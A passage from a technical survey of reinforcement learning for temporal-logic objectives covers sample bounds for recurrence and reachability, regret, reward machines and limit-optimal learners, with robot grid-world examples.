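The number of samples is polynomial but can be very large. In one experiment, a robot in a grid world had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and the recurrence time was 19 for ε = 1/20. With δ = 1/10, the formula requires about 71 million samples per state-action pair, and guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. Perez and colleagues conclude that the required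 number of samples may be needlessly large in practice.

If the learner knows only a lower bound p_min on the positive transition probabilities, Perez and colleagues bound the recurrence time by

T ≤ 2S · log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^S).

For 12 states, ε = 1/20 and p_min = 0.2, this comes to about 22 billion steps. So knowing the smallest probability is enough in theory, but knowing the recurrence time can be far more useful.

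### Why recurrence takes more samples than reachability

Dominik Wagner and colleagues find nearly the smallest possible number of samples when the learner can sample any action in any state. Their bound uses the transient time B, which is the longest expected time that a run takes to settle under any deterministic memoryless policy. For reachability, roughly B/ε² samples per state-action pair are enough, and some problems require that many. For recurrence the number is roughly

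1/p + B/ε²,

where p is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities inside maximal end components. Both formulas leave out logarithmic factors. The results cover a single recurrence task as well as two tasks with a threshold.

To see where 1/p comes from, suppose a robot must charge infinitely often and can choose between two doors. The first door has a working charger behind it with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. The second has a charger that works with some small probability β at each step. If β is positive, the robot should choose the second door, where it will charge infinitely often with probability 1. If β is 0, it should choose the first.

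The robot settles in a room within a couple of steps whichever door it chooses, so B is small and gives no information about β. The learner has to see the second charger work, which takes about 1/β samples. If the robot had to charge only once, its history would settle only when the charger worked, so the transient time would be about 1/β.

The learner first identifies the maximal end components from the transitions it has seen. The bound p ensures that it sees the transitions that hold a component together, and B ensures that it sees the ways out. It then merges each component into a single state and solves a reachability problem. If N samples per state-action pair are available, the chance of identifying the components wrongly is at most

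S²A · e^(−Np) + SA · e^(−N/B).

### Learning while performing the task

A PAC guarantee concerns the policy that the learner eventually returns or, in some versions, how many bad policies it uses along the way. Majumdar and colleagues study how much success the robot loses while it learns. If the best policy succeeds with probability v* and the policy in episode k succeeds with probability v_k, the regret after K episodes is

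R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

A robot that always used a policy 0.1 worse than the best would have regret 0.1K after K episodes. Majumdar and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √K with high probability, so its average regret per episode tends to zero. They describe it as the first such algorithm for LTL tasks. The algorithm also needs a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities.

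The algorithm uses this bound to learn which transitions are possible. It can then find the accepting end components, which reduces the task to reaching one of them while avoiding failure. To do this, it keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability and follows the policy that would be best if the most favourable values were true. Each episode has a deadline, because a robot that could no longer succeed might otherwise never start another episode. In a grid-world test on reach-and-avoid tasks, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than the method of Perez and colleagues.

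### Rewards that work in every world

Translating the task into a discounted reward and using a standard learner does not, in general, avoid these assumptions. Since the transition probabilities are unknown, one translation should work for all of them. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward does this for reachability, even if the reward may depend on the whole history.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the dock, with discount factor γ = 0.99. A fast route gets it there in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. A slow route gets it there with probability 0.001 at each step, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. The expected discounted reward is 0.89 for the fast route and 0.09 for the slow one. Raising γ to 0.9999 changes these values to 0.90 and 0.91, so the slow route becomes better. But if the slow route's probability per step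 were 0.00001, its value would be 0.09 even with the higher γ. The safe values of γ and ζ in the earlier reward schemes therefore depend on the world.

Average rewards can express reachability and safety. For F dock, the robot earns 1 at every step after it first reaches the dock. But Alur and colleagues prove that average rewards cannot express GF dock if a finite-state machine computes them from the labels alone. Such a machine must give an average reward at least some amount c higher for staying at the dock forever than for staying away. If the robot keeps returning to the dock but does so rarely enough, its average is within c/2 of what it can earn by staying away. A route that keeps the robot at the dock forever with probability just below 1, and otherwise fails, then earns more than the route with rare but certain returns.

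That proof left open whether rewards based on the world's transitions, rather than just its labels, could work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* proves that they can if they have memory. Without memory, they fail even when the probabilities are known, as in the earlier example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once.

A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine that reads each transition of the world, updates its own state and pays a reward that may depend on that state. If the possible transitions are known, though not their probabilities, the machine works as follows:

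1. Track the product state by running the deterministic Rabin automaton.
2. Choose accepting end components with a single action per state. Together they must cover every product state that lies in any such component. If a state lies in several, use the first on the list.
3. Pay 1 for each step in a covered state, as long as the agent always takes the chosen action there.
4. If the agent ever takes a different action in a covered state, pay nothing from then on.

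With probability 1, a run earns an average of 1 if it settles in one of the chosen components and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected average reward is therefore at most its success probability, and an optimal agent can make the two equal. The single actions in step 2 are necessary because a run may stay in a larger accepting component and still fail. For GF dock, the hall and the dock together form an accepting component, but the robot should earn nothing for waiting in the hall forever.

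This machine needs only one more state than the Rabin automaton, however many pairs the automaton has. If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine must also record every product transition that occurs and recompute the components whenever a new one appears. Its rewards then depend on the transitions recorded so far, and an agent that has lost its reward by deviating can receive reward again after discovering a new transition.

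The record makes the machine exponentially large in general. The petrol-station world has two places, two actions and three automaton states. Each action has two possible destinations, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 product transitions to track, and up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) sets of transitions.

This construction is consistent with the earlier impossibility result for Rabin automata, which applies only to rewards that depend solely on the automaton's transition. The reward here also depends on the world's state and on past discoveries.

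### Optimal in the limit

Alur and colleagues had also left open whether any learner converges to optimal policies for all LTL tasks without any information about the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* uses its translation to construct such a learner for all ω-regular tasks. In round k, it runs a PAC learner for discounted rewards with γ = 1 − 1/k, error 1/k and failure probability 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the learner outputs is optimal, but it cannot detect when it has reached that round.

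Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, obtain a similar result for reachability without using rewards. In stage k, their algorithm uses 2⁻ᵏ as a guessed lower bound on every positive transition probability, as the permitted error, and as the permitted failure probability. It then collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee that holds if the guess is correct.

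Suppose the smallest positive probability is 0.001 and the best policy's success probability is at least 0.01 higher than that of any suboptimal policy. From stage 10 onwards, the guess is correct and the permitted error is too small to allow a suboptimal policy. The probability that any of these stages fails is at most 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹ + … = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. The designer can run the algorithm without knowing the smallest positive probability or the gap between policies, but would need both to know that stage 10 is late enough.

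Palasamudram and colleagues say the earlier method guarantees convergence only in value, but its theorem for average rewards also guarantees a round after which every policy is optimal. They go further by relating that round to properties of the MDP and testing the method on standard benchmarks, where optimal policies emerged quickly. They also point out that low regret is a weaker guarantee. For example, a robot that fails in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise uses an optimal policy, has regret of at most √K over K episodes but never stops using bad policies.

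Both methods estimate the transition probabilities. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) avoids this by using Q-learning without discounting. The algorithm fixes the value of the target at 1 and of every other final state at 0, and moves each remaining estimate towards the best estimate at the next state. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, it stores about 4,000 value estimates, while a full model has up to 4 million transition probabilities. On benchmarks, a version that updates each episode from its last step backwards needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier model-based method.

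Their convergence proof assumes that there are no end components outside the final states. This rules out the waiting room, where the value of waiting only has to satisfy v = v, which is true of any value. Every run then ends with probability 1, and the proof uses the expected time until it ends in place of the discounting used in ordinary Q-learning.

Chang and Bansal argue that the assumption is not a real restriction, because merging each maximal end component into one state removes the components from any MDP. But merging them requires knowing which transitions are possible, and their learner does not store this information. This problem matters most for endless tasks such as GF dock, since the robot carries them out inside an end component. Finding those components also adds the term 1/p to the number of samples for recurrence.
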